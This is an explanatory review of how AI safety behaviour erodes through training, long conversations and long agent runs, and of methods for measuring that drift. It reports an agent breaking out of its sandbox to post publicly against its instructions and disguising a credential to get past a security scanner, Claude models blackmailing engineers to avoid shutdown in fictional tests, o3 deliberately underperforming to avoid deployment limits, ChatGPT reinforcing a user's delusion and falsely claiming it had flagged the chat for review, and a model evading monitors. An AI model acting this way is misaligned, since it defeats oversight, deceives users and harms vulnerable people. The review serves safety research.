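Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, compared with 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The version trained with reinforcement learning was no more accurate on the questions both attempted. Rewarding only correct answers favours guessing over declining, because a guess is sometimes right.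 But the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since a version trained on worked solutions left only 76 questions unanswered. The questions were harmless, and it isn't clear whether these models would also decline fewer dangerous requests.

### Refusals that disappear at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it would refuse, then applied the classifier to every token of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In several poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal rose early, stayed high and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. This "refusal cliff" occurs late in a single response and does not show when the models lost safety during training. Some reasoning models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking,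 showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse until the last moment, but the classifier may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects rather than an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusals came from harmful requests, and its examples of ordinary answers came from harmless chats. A high score would then mean only that the model was processing a harmful request.

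Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They identified a small set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that seemed to suppress refusal. Switching off 3% of these heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also increased refusals, which fits the results from Qwen3's reasoning switch.

### Repairing reasoning models

Yin and colleagues used the size of the drop to choose examples for further safety training. Training on 700 of about 40,000 available examples reduced the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. Both models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the experiment does not show that damage from reinforcement learning is equally easy to repair.

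Latif and colleagues repaired the safety behaviour of VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-3B. They made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. They repeated this up to 300 times, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. They used a system prompt to encourage safe behaviour during training and removed it for the final test.

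| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| After repair | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| After repair without the weight penalty | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| After GRPO with the same safety reward | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The repaired model's unsafe rate was close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO used 1,000 different prompts and a different amount of computation. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, used the same model to provide the reward and judge the final test, and had already checked earlier versions on the test requests. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

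Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve safety when the reward includes it. Jia and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model with such a reward and improved both its safety and its performance in mathematics. Supervised training on the same safety data worked well for that model but barely helped a model from a different family.

### Evidence from large training runs

These experiments used small models and mostly short training runs. Most public evidence on larger runs comes from developers, and much of it concerns reinforcement learning before safety training.

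OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tracked a model similar to the company's o4-mini through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. Before this stage, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. The pipeline included no safety training. As reinforcement learning continued, scores improved on all the chat tests of honesty, rule-following and similar behaviour except one, which tested whether the model would resort to blackmail.

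The documents' influence mostly faded on tests that didn't resemble them. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved systems still did best, and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved ones did worst. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly among the three copies.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more lasting effects from training Claude models on documents about the company's principles, stories about admirable AI systems and examples of ethical advice. It found that the improvements did not degrade during reinforcement learning and that behaviour continued to improve. However, Anthropic's usual reinforcement learning includes tasks that reward harmlessness, so the findings may not apply when the reward covers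 only capability.

In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues argued that erosion did not cause an earlier failure, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that the models had never properly learned how to behave as agents in such situations. Part of their evidence was that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even without the new data.

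Improving scores can mislead if a model learns to recognise tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied copies of its reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% across a set of such tests. In one test, where the model could give false answers to a safety board, its rate of misconduct fluctuated but ended near its starting level.

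OpenAI also compared a late copy from this stage with the released o3, which had since gone through safety training. Misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that tempted the model to falsify records, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions on its deployment. Capabilities training can't erode safety training that comes after it, but safety training doesn't improve every behaviour.

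Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether o3's behaviour depended on what it believed would earn a reward. They trained two copies of a saved model on invented documents. One copy read that the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to decide whether to break a promise in order to finish a coding task. The two copies behaved similarly when the model had been saved early in reinforcement learning, but when it had been saved late, their honesty differed greatly depending on what they had read about the grader. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore stop doing so where it expects a different reward, although these models also had no safety training.

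Eshuijs and colleagues cite an Anthropic paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), as evidence that models which learn to exploit loopholes in the reward can also misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI ran two of that paper's evaluations on the saved o3 models and found no such misbehaviour, but those models had rarely exploited loopholes successfully during training.

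Adding some safety data to reinforcement learning may help, much as replay does in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a larger set of ordinary tasks. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than one trained with the same amount of computation but without this data. In a separate test, a model with this training also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Some of that resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general. The researchers did not test whether the traits survived a later stage that rewarded only capability.

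Very little has been published about long runs of capabilities training on models that have already had safety training. OpenAI mentions one such experiment in a footnote and reports that the model reasoned more about how it would be rewarded, but the company gives no figures and had not studied the result in depth. None of the developers' reports described here tracks refusals of harmful requests through such a run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators test saved copies of models during training, which could provide these measurements.

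## Reports from deployed systems

Outsiders can't follow how a commercial model's weights change during training, so reports from deployed systems mostly concern long conversations and tasks. The evidence consists of company statements, users' chat logs, and a detailed account from OpenAI of an agent that broke its limits. These sources cover much longer runs than most experiments, but they rarely include a control.

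### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after finding that longer ones were more likely to depart from the intended tone. In August 2025, following reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

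A conversation does not change the model's weights, so OpenAI's description fits trained behaviour that has less effect in a long context. OpenAI did not explain why this happens, how often, or after how many messages. Separately, it reported that its classifiers, the programs that check content for danger, sometimes underestimated how severe content was and failed to block it. A harmful answer late in a long chat could involve failures by both the model and the classifier.

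OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations, adjusting the thresholds at which classifiers block content, and researching how to keep ChatGPT's behaviour safe when a user starts a new chat. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. In a follow-up, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it planned to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, because such models had applied its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

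### OpenAI's later measurements

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI based the estimate on a test built from realistic scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures. It also reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer when users asked for self-harm or suicide instructions, and that its safety held up better over long conversations.

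The meaning of the 95% depends on whether OpenAI counted individual replies or whole conversations. If 5% of replies were unacceptable and failures were independent, a user who made 20 such requests would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one unacceptable reply. If 5% of conversations contained an unacceptable reply, the chance would be 5% however many requests the user made in the conversation. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to a typical user, because OpenAI chose difficult cases.

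Length may not be the only reason these conversations are difficult. In the GPT-5.1 system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI says its offline tests are typically very long conversations that already contain undesired behaviour from earlier models. Robinette and colleagues found that models often copy such behaviour. A model could therefore fail because of the earlier replies, even if length alone had no effect.

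OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further progress in tests where signs of danger emerged gradually. In long single conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, but if the share of safe responses for suicide and self-harm rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before the update, because it can't exceed 100% afterwards.

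That would be far below the 95% from October, but the tests were different. In the May tests, the model had to connect hints from many messages to recognise the danger, and a model can fail at this without having lost any safety behaviour.

The same update introduced "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about serious warning signs in earlier chats. They preserve this information after the original text has left the context, much as pinned rules do after compaction. In tests spanning several conversations, the measure of safe responses for GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The company again gave no starting rates.

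Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has cautioned against relying on such disclosures. In a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he argues that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Adler has also analysed one of the longest chatbot exchanges known to have harmed a user. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no psychiatric history, became convinced while talking to ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange lasted more than 300 hours.

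Brooks at first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, the chatbot told him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that it also told Brooks the world's fate was in his hands and urged him to report security vulnerabilities to government agencies.

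After about three weeks, Brooks recognised the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. He then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, and repeated this when he questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. When Brooks contacted the company directly, its support staff sent generic replies, including instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

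Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that the company's classifiers could detect excessive validation, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

The transcripts don't establish that ChatGPT's safety behaviour faded, because Brooks's beliefs became more extreme along with its replies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributed part of the problem to the model's tendency to agree too much, which could have been present from the first message. To test for decay, researchers would give the same version of ChatGPT an identical claim at the start of a conversation and after a long history. Gemini's more sceptical response isn't such a test, because Brooks had changed the model as well as the context.

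The exchange was also too long to fit in ChatGPT's context window. A million words is about 1.3 million tokens, more than even a million-token window can hold. A message from the third week therefore didn't necessarily have a longer context than one from the second.

Nolan also describes the reverse case, in which ChatGPT's first replies to a man in crisis appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, but its safety filters later activated and it urged him to seek help.

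One case also cannot show how common such harm is, especially since Brooks's transcripts attracted attention because the outcome was so bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a rough base rate from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values, though the rate was substantially higher in conversations about subjects such as relationships. OpenAI responded to Adler's findings by saying that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

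### Chat logs from other users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that safeguards may degrade over many turns, but also that these topics may keep users talking. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, so the behaviour may have lengthened some conversations.

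A second study, *DelusionEval* (2026), avoids this problem by controlling how much history the model receives. Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of these users' logs. At each user message, they gave a newer model the original conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They never added this reply to the conversation, so a model's mistakes couldn't accumulate. An LLM judge scored each reply for 16 behaviours.

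The researchers then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before the excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The table compares the original chatbots' replies with GPT-5.4's and shows the estimated effect of adding 100 earlier messages.

| Behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-5.4, excerpt only | Effect of 100 extra messages |
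|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 15.6% | About +4 points |
| Romantic or close personal attachment | 67.0% | 11.1% | About +6 points |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | About 21% | No clear effect |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | Under 1% | No clear effect |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | 63.2% | About −4 points |

These estimates account for how often the earlier replies contained the same kind of behaviour, so simple copying probably doesn't explain them. The extra messages could still have influenced the model in other ways, since they came from conversations that had gone badly wrong. A control with an equally long but harmless history would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

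The table overstates the improvement between models. Moore, Mock and colleagues selected excerpts in which the original chatbots behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. When they tested GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, its rate of delusional content was only 50.3%. The original ChatGPT sessions may also have included system prompts or memories of other chats that the test left out. GPT-5.4 still did much better than GPT-4o, but more reasoning made no statistically clear difference to its results in any category.

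Longer conversation histories don't make every model less safe. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls and colleagues tested five chatbots with different amounts of history from a simulated conversation with a delusional user. Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* describes three levels of history, from a new chat to a long series of exchanges. According to SoftwareSeni's *Chatbot safety engineering*, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. A longer history contains more evidence that the user is unwell, and some models may use that evidence better than others. The study used a single simulated user, so the ranking of models might change with a different one.

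### A long-running agent at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods had taken unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. The actions occurred while a limited number of staff had monitored access to the model. The same model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

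In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent external access, and after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

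In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It openly described these actions in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When the company trained the model to remember them better, the model "remained aligned" through longer runs.

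Checking each action separately had not been enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of the agent's work so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

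OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. However, the reconstructed environments were imperfect and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may have contained no misbehaviour to catch. The tasks also came from known failures, so the test doesn't measure how well the safeguards detect new kinds of failure.

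One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before running and did no damage, but a similar command could be serious if it succeeded.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, and was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company gave no violation rates, false-alarm rates or number of runs. Without the number of runs, the clean record is hard to interpret. If 100 independent runs produced no serious violation, the true rate could be as high as about 3% per run, whereas with 10,000 runs the upper limit would be about 0.03%.

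### Decay, persistence and skill

OpenAI's clearest evidence of in-context decay is that its model recalled instructions less well on long runs. Training the model to remember them helped, which suggests that poor recall caused some of the unwanted behaviour, although OpenAI published no figures comparing the model before and after this training. It also didn't specify whether the instructions were still in the context. Compaction may have removed some of them, as it did in about a fifth of cases in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied.

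Forgetting does not explain the scanner incident, because the model had just encountered the block and described its workaround. In the contest incident, the model may have lost track of the instruction to use only Slack, or it may have prioritized the conflicting instruction from the contest.

The model's persistence could explain much of the increase in violations, even if its safety behaviour did not fade. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying. Each further attempt is another chance to break a rule, so violations would increase even if the rate per attempt stayed constant.

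The new model was also better at finding weaknesses. Earlier models gave up on the public submission in the contest after failing to get out of the sandbox. They may have broken fewer rules partly because they were less skilled, so a newer model can break more rules without being less inclined to follow them.

Placing the same barrier early in some runs and late in others would help distinguish decay from persistence. Decay would be the likelier explanation if the model's first response to the barrier was less safe when it appeared late in a run. Violations that came only after repeated attempts would suggest persistence.

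### Long tasks in later system cards

OpenAI's later system cards report mixed progress on agents. The *GPT-5.6 system card* found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, although the absolute rates remained low. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models.

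The Astra card also reports greater resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), "including across longer trajectories". In one test, an attacker gets several attempts, each of which can last many turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate will fall as attempts are added, whether or not safety fades.

Another test measured how often an agent resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it read, such as a web page. The average success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one failure at the old rate and 19% at the new one. Small gains per step can make a large difference over a long task. But the average doesn't show whether an agent becomes easier to mislead as the task goes on.

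When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour from internal use to all external use of the model with tools. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers full trajectories, including this reasoning. If a monitor depends on the reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, a drop in flags may partly reflect violations that have become harder to detect.

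## Methods for tracking drift and how well they work

A measured violation rate can change because the model changed or because the way of measuring it changed. Every method for tracking drift has some error, which is sometimes larger than the effect researchers are looking for. The table compares seven methods.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule check | Violations a program can define, such as an email to an outside address | Harm that takes judgement to recognise | Almost nothing |
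| LLM judge | Violations that depend on meaning | Small changes in rare violations | One model call per answer |
| Restatement probe | Rules the model can't retrieve | Rules it can repeat but doesn't follow | One extra answer each time |
| Divergence from a reference model | Any change in predictions relative to the reference | Drift that both models share | Running a second model on the same text |
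| Reading of internal activations | Changes that may not show in the output | Problems unlike those used to build the detector | Access to the weights and a one-off setup |
| Monitor of whole trajectories | Harmful sequences of acceptable steps | Violations that leave no recognisable trace | Rereading a growing history |
| Fixed safety tests at each training checkpoint | Erosion, and roughly when it began | Failures that need a long context | Hundreds of answers per checkpoint |

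### Rule checks and LLM judges

An automatic check is the best choice for any rule that can be written as code, because a program applies the rule the same way every time. But it misses changes that the rule doesn't cover. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single computer command with no introduction, either after a real coding session or after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, several models still passed the format check but wrote far longer answers, in the strongest cases at least ten times as long.

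LLM judges can assess meaning, but their scores depend on which model does the judging. ContextEcho mainly measures persona drift, such as when a coding assistant that normally denies having preferences starts to name Python as its favourite language. This changes the assistant's manner rather than its safety, but judges face the same difficulties in scoring both. Across 57 long sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Five judges from different model families disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. They did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so judges may be better at comparing models than at measuring how much any one model drifts.

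Judges' errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. If the true violation rate is 1%, the judge will flag about 5.9% of answers. Most of those flags are false alarms, so a doubling of the true rate would be hard to notice because it would raise the share flagged to only 6.7%. Kruthof's judge instead missed most of the violations that human raters found.

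Researchers can correct for such errors by having people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would give an estimate of 0.4%.

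### Probes, text comparisons and trajectory monitors

In DriftBench, models often passed restatement probes but broke the rules they had restated. Ding and colleagues similarly found that models kept to the assistant persona when asked directly what they were, even though their answers to questions about their preferences had shifted.

Other methods measure how similar two texts are. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations between people with set personalities, repeats the same questions during a conversation and compares the answers with those given before it began. It converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the vectors for the earlier and later answers. The baseline is the model's own earlier answer, so it cannot drift along with the model, which is a risk in Dongre and colleagues' method. But an embedding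 changes with any change in content, including harmless ones.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares users' prompts with examples of good and bad requests. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it can work with commercial models. It can flag a risky request, but it doesn't show how the model responded. Its developers set the alarm thresholds using only 100 synthetic prompts.

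Unlike these methods, OpenAI's trajectory monitor can catch a series of steps that each look acceptable. The computation required grows quickly with the length of the run. If an agent takes 1,000 actions of 500 tokens each, its history reaches 500,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads the whole history after every action must process about 250 million. Rereading it after every 50th action would take about 5 million, but the agent could then take up to 49 actions between checks. Reusing stored results can reduce the computation needed for frequent checks.

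### Safety tests at training checkpoints

A developer can detect erosion of safety behaviour by saving copies of a model during training and scoring each one's responses to the same harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues studied how stable these scores are, using 150 fine-tuned copies of two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data.

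Five tests of the same copy of a model at a temperature of 0.7 gave different scores. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and this randomness caused the variation. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but most people use higher settings. The spread in scores was generally wider after fine-tuning than before.

Changing the random seed for training added more variation. After four passes, for example, Llama's results ranged from 73% to 82%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate of compliance with unsafe requests in every setup but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Llama's ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned copy might have reached a different conclusion.

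The score is also a poor measure of how harmful the answers are. For hate-speech requests, Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of the answers with a separate tool. Fine-tuning raised both the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers. Llama complied with more requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers barely changed. In one case, the judge counted an essentially harmless answer from Llama as compliance.

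These problems matter for small differences, such as those between two protective methods. They don't cast doubt on the finding that fine-tuning on new data damaged safety, because compliance rose substantially in every such setup.

Reliable testing takes many answers. Running 440 requests five times on each of 20 checkpoints requires 44,000 answers, and repeating the training would add more. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of ten independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the best score for release will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, and should retest it on new requests.

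### Warning signs in the weights and the training data

Changes in a model's weights may reveal drift earlier than its answers do. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. They used the difference between each version's weights and the starting model's to define a danger direction and a safety direction. Moving the starting model's weights in the danger direction made it less safe, and moving them in the safety direction made it safer.

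The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights had moved in each direction. Movement towards danger grew from 0 to about 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. Most of the change in the weights came before most of the damage. This fits the general shape of Springer and colleagues' theory but doesn't test its fourth-power formula. A developer who wanted to use the movement as an alarm would need to know how much movement is safe for a particular model.

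The same directions can help identify risky data before training. The method, called SQSD, gives each training example a score in three steps:

1. Calculate how the weights would change after one training step on that example alone.
2. For each part of the model being trained, scale this change to a standard length and measure how far it points towards danger and towards safety.
3. Subtract the safety figure from the danger figure, then add up the results for all the parts.

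Without the scaling in step 2, examples with short answers tend to score higher even when they do no more damage. A high score means roughly that the harmful version of the model would assign the example's answer a higher probability than the safe version would. An example can therefore score high even if a content filter doesn't flag it. Wang and colleagues report that the scores were still useful for models of other designs and sizes, and for training all the weights instead of using LoRA.

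SQSD's main weakness is that it scores each example by a single training step, so it could miss the delayed damage that Springer and colleagues' theory predicts. It also requires two extra training runs to find the directions and a separate calculation for every example.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Activation methods use the numbers a model computes while processing text. In an early example, *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues study prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page. They call the result task drift because the model departs from the task its user set.

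Their detector records the model's activations after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads the retrieved document, then subtracts the first set from the second. A simple classifier, trained on documents with and without inserted instructions, uses the difference to predict whether the document contains such instructions. Both recordings use a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, which should make the current task more prominent in its activations.

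The researchers measured accuracy with ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless document. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was at least 0.99 on six models, although its training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions. On a harder private set, which included long documents, several languages and code, the AUC for one model fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

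Even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can raise many false alarms. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width, and the alarm threshold lets through 99% of harmless documents, the detector would catch about 83% of attacks at an AUC of 0.99 and 42% at 0.934. If one document in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 8% of the alarms would be for real attacks, even at the higher AUC.

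The detector also responds about equally whether or not the model obeys the inserted instruction. This is useful for blocking suspicious documents, but an alarm doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed the method for a sudden change caused by a new document, and did not test it on gradual decay over a long conversation.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of up to 15 turns. It built on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which linked character traits to directions in a model's activations. To find the direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters, the researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge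 removed the answers in which the model did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get the Assistant Axis. A reading shows how far along this axis the model's activations lie.

The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the readings, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the readings changed from one answer to the next. The readings therefore seem to depend more on what the user has just said than on drift that builds up on its own.

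Lu and colleagues tested whether the readings predicted harm by having models answer one question in a role and then giving them one of 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the readings accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant persona as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models with readings near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers in this test.

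A reading near the assistant end of the axis may be less reassuring for agents. In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, agents broke their rules during ordinary programming work, and Lu and colleagues saw little movement along the axis in that kind of conversation. An agent can break a rule, for example by emailing an outsider, while still behaving exactly like an assistant. The refusal direction was also a weak indicator of safety after fine-tuning.

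Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene, through a method called activation capping that sets a minimum reading. If the minimum is 5 and the reading falls to 3, the software adds 2 units along the axis, but it leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. Capping in several layers cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the figure may be slightly optimistic.

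### A formula for when answers turn harmful

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for predicting when a chatbot's answers will turn from desirable to undesirable. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derives the first version for a single attention head. A later version appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) presents the formula as a safeguard for small chatbots that run on phones without an internet connection and so can't use online safety filters.

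The method's formula, described in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), uses three vectors: C for the conversation so far, B for desirable answers and D for undesirable ones. To obtain B and D for the question "Is the Earth flat?", the researchers averaged a model's internal states over six phrases of each kind, such as "The Earth is round" for B and "The Earth is flat" for D. A dot product such as C·B is larger when the two vectors point in more similar directions.

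The formula follows from a simplified attention head. Suppose a model has already written n desirable phrases. Its latest phrase gives the conversation a weight of e^(B·C) and each desirable phrase a weight of e^(B·B). The model's new state is the weighted sum of these vectors, and its next phrase is undesirable if the state has a larger dot product with D than with B. The turning point comes when the two dot products are equal, which gives

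n* = [C·(D − B) ÷ B·(B − D)] × e^(B·(C − B))

For example, if C·B = 2, C·D = 1, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.5, the part in square brackets is −1 ÷ −0.5 = 2, and the last factor is e, or about 2.72. Their product is about 5.4, so the model would write six desirable phrases before an undesirable one. Each desirable phrase brings the model closer to switching because B·D is larger than B·B. If B·B were larger than B·D and C·B were still larger than C·D, the model would never switch. If C·D were larger than C·B, the first phrase would be undesirable.

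Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, using three questions about a flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people. In 19 of 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later. Leaving out two borderline cases gives 18 of 19, the figure that Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports for the published version.

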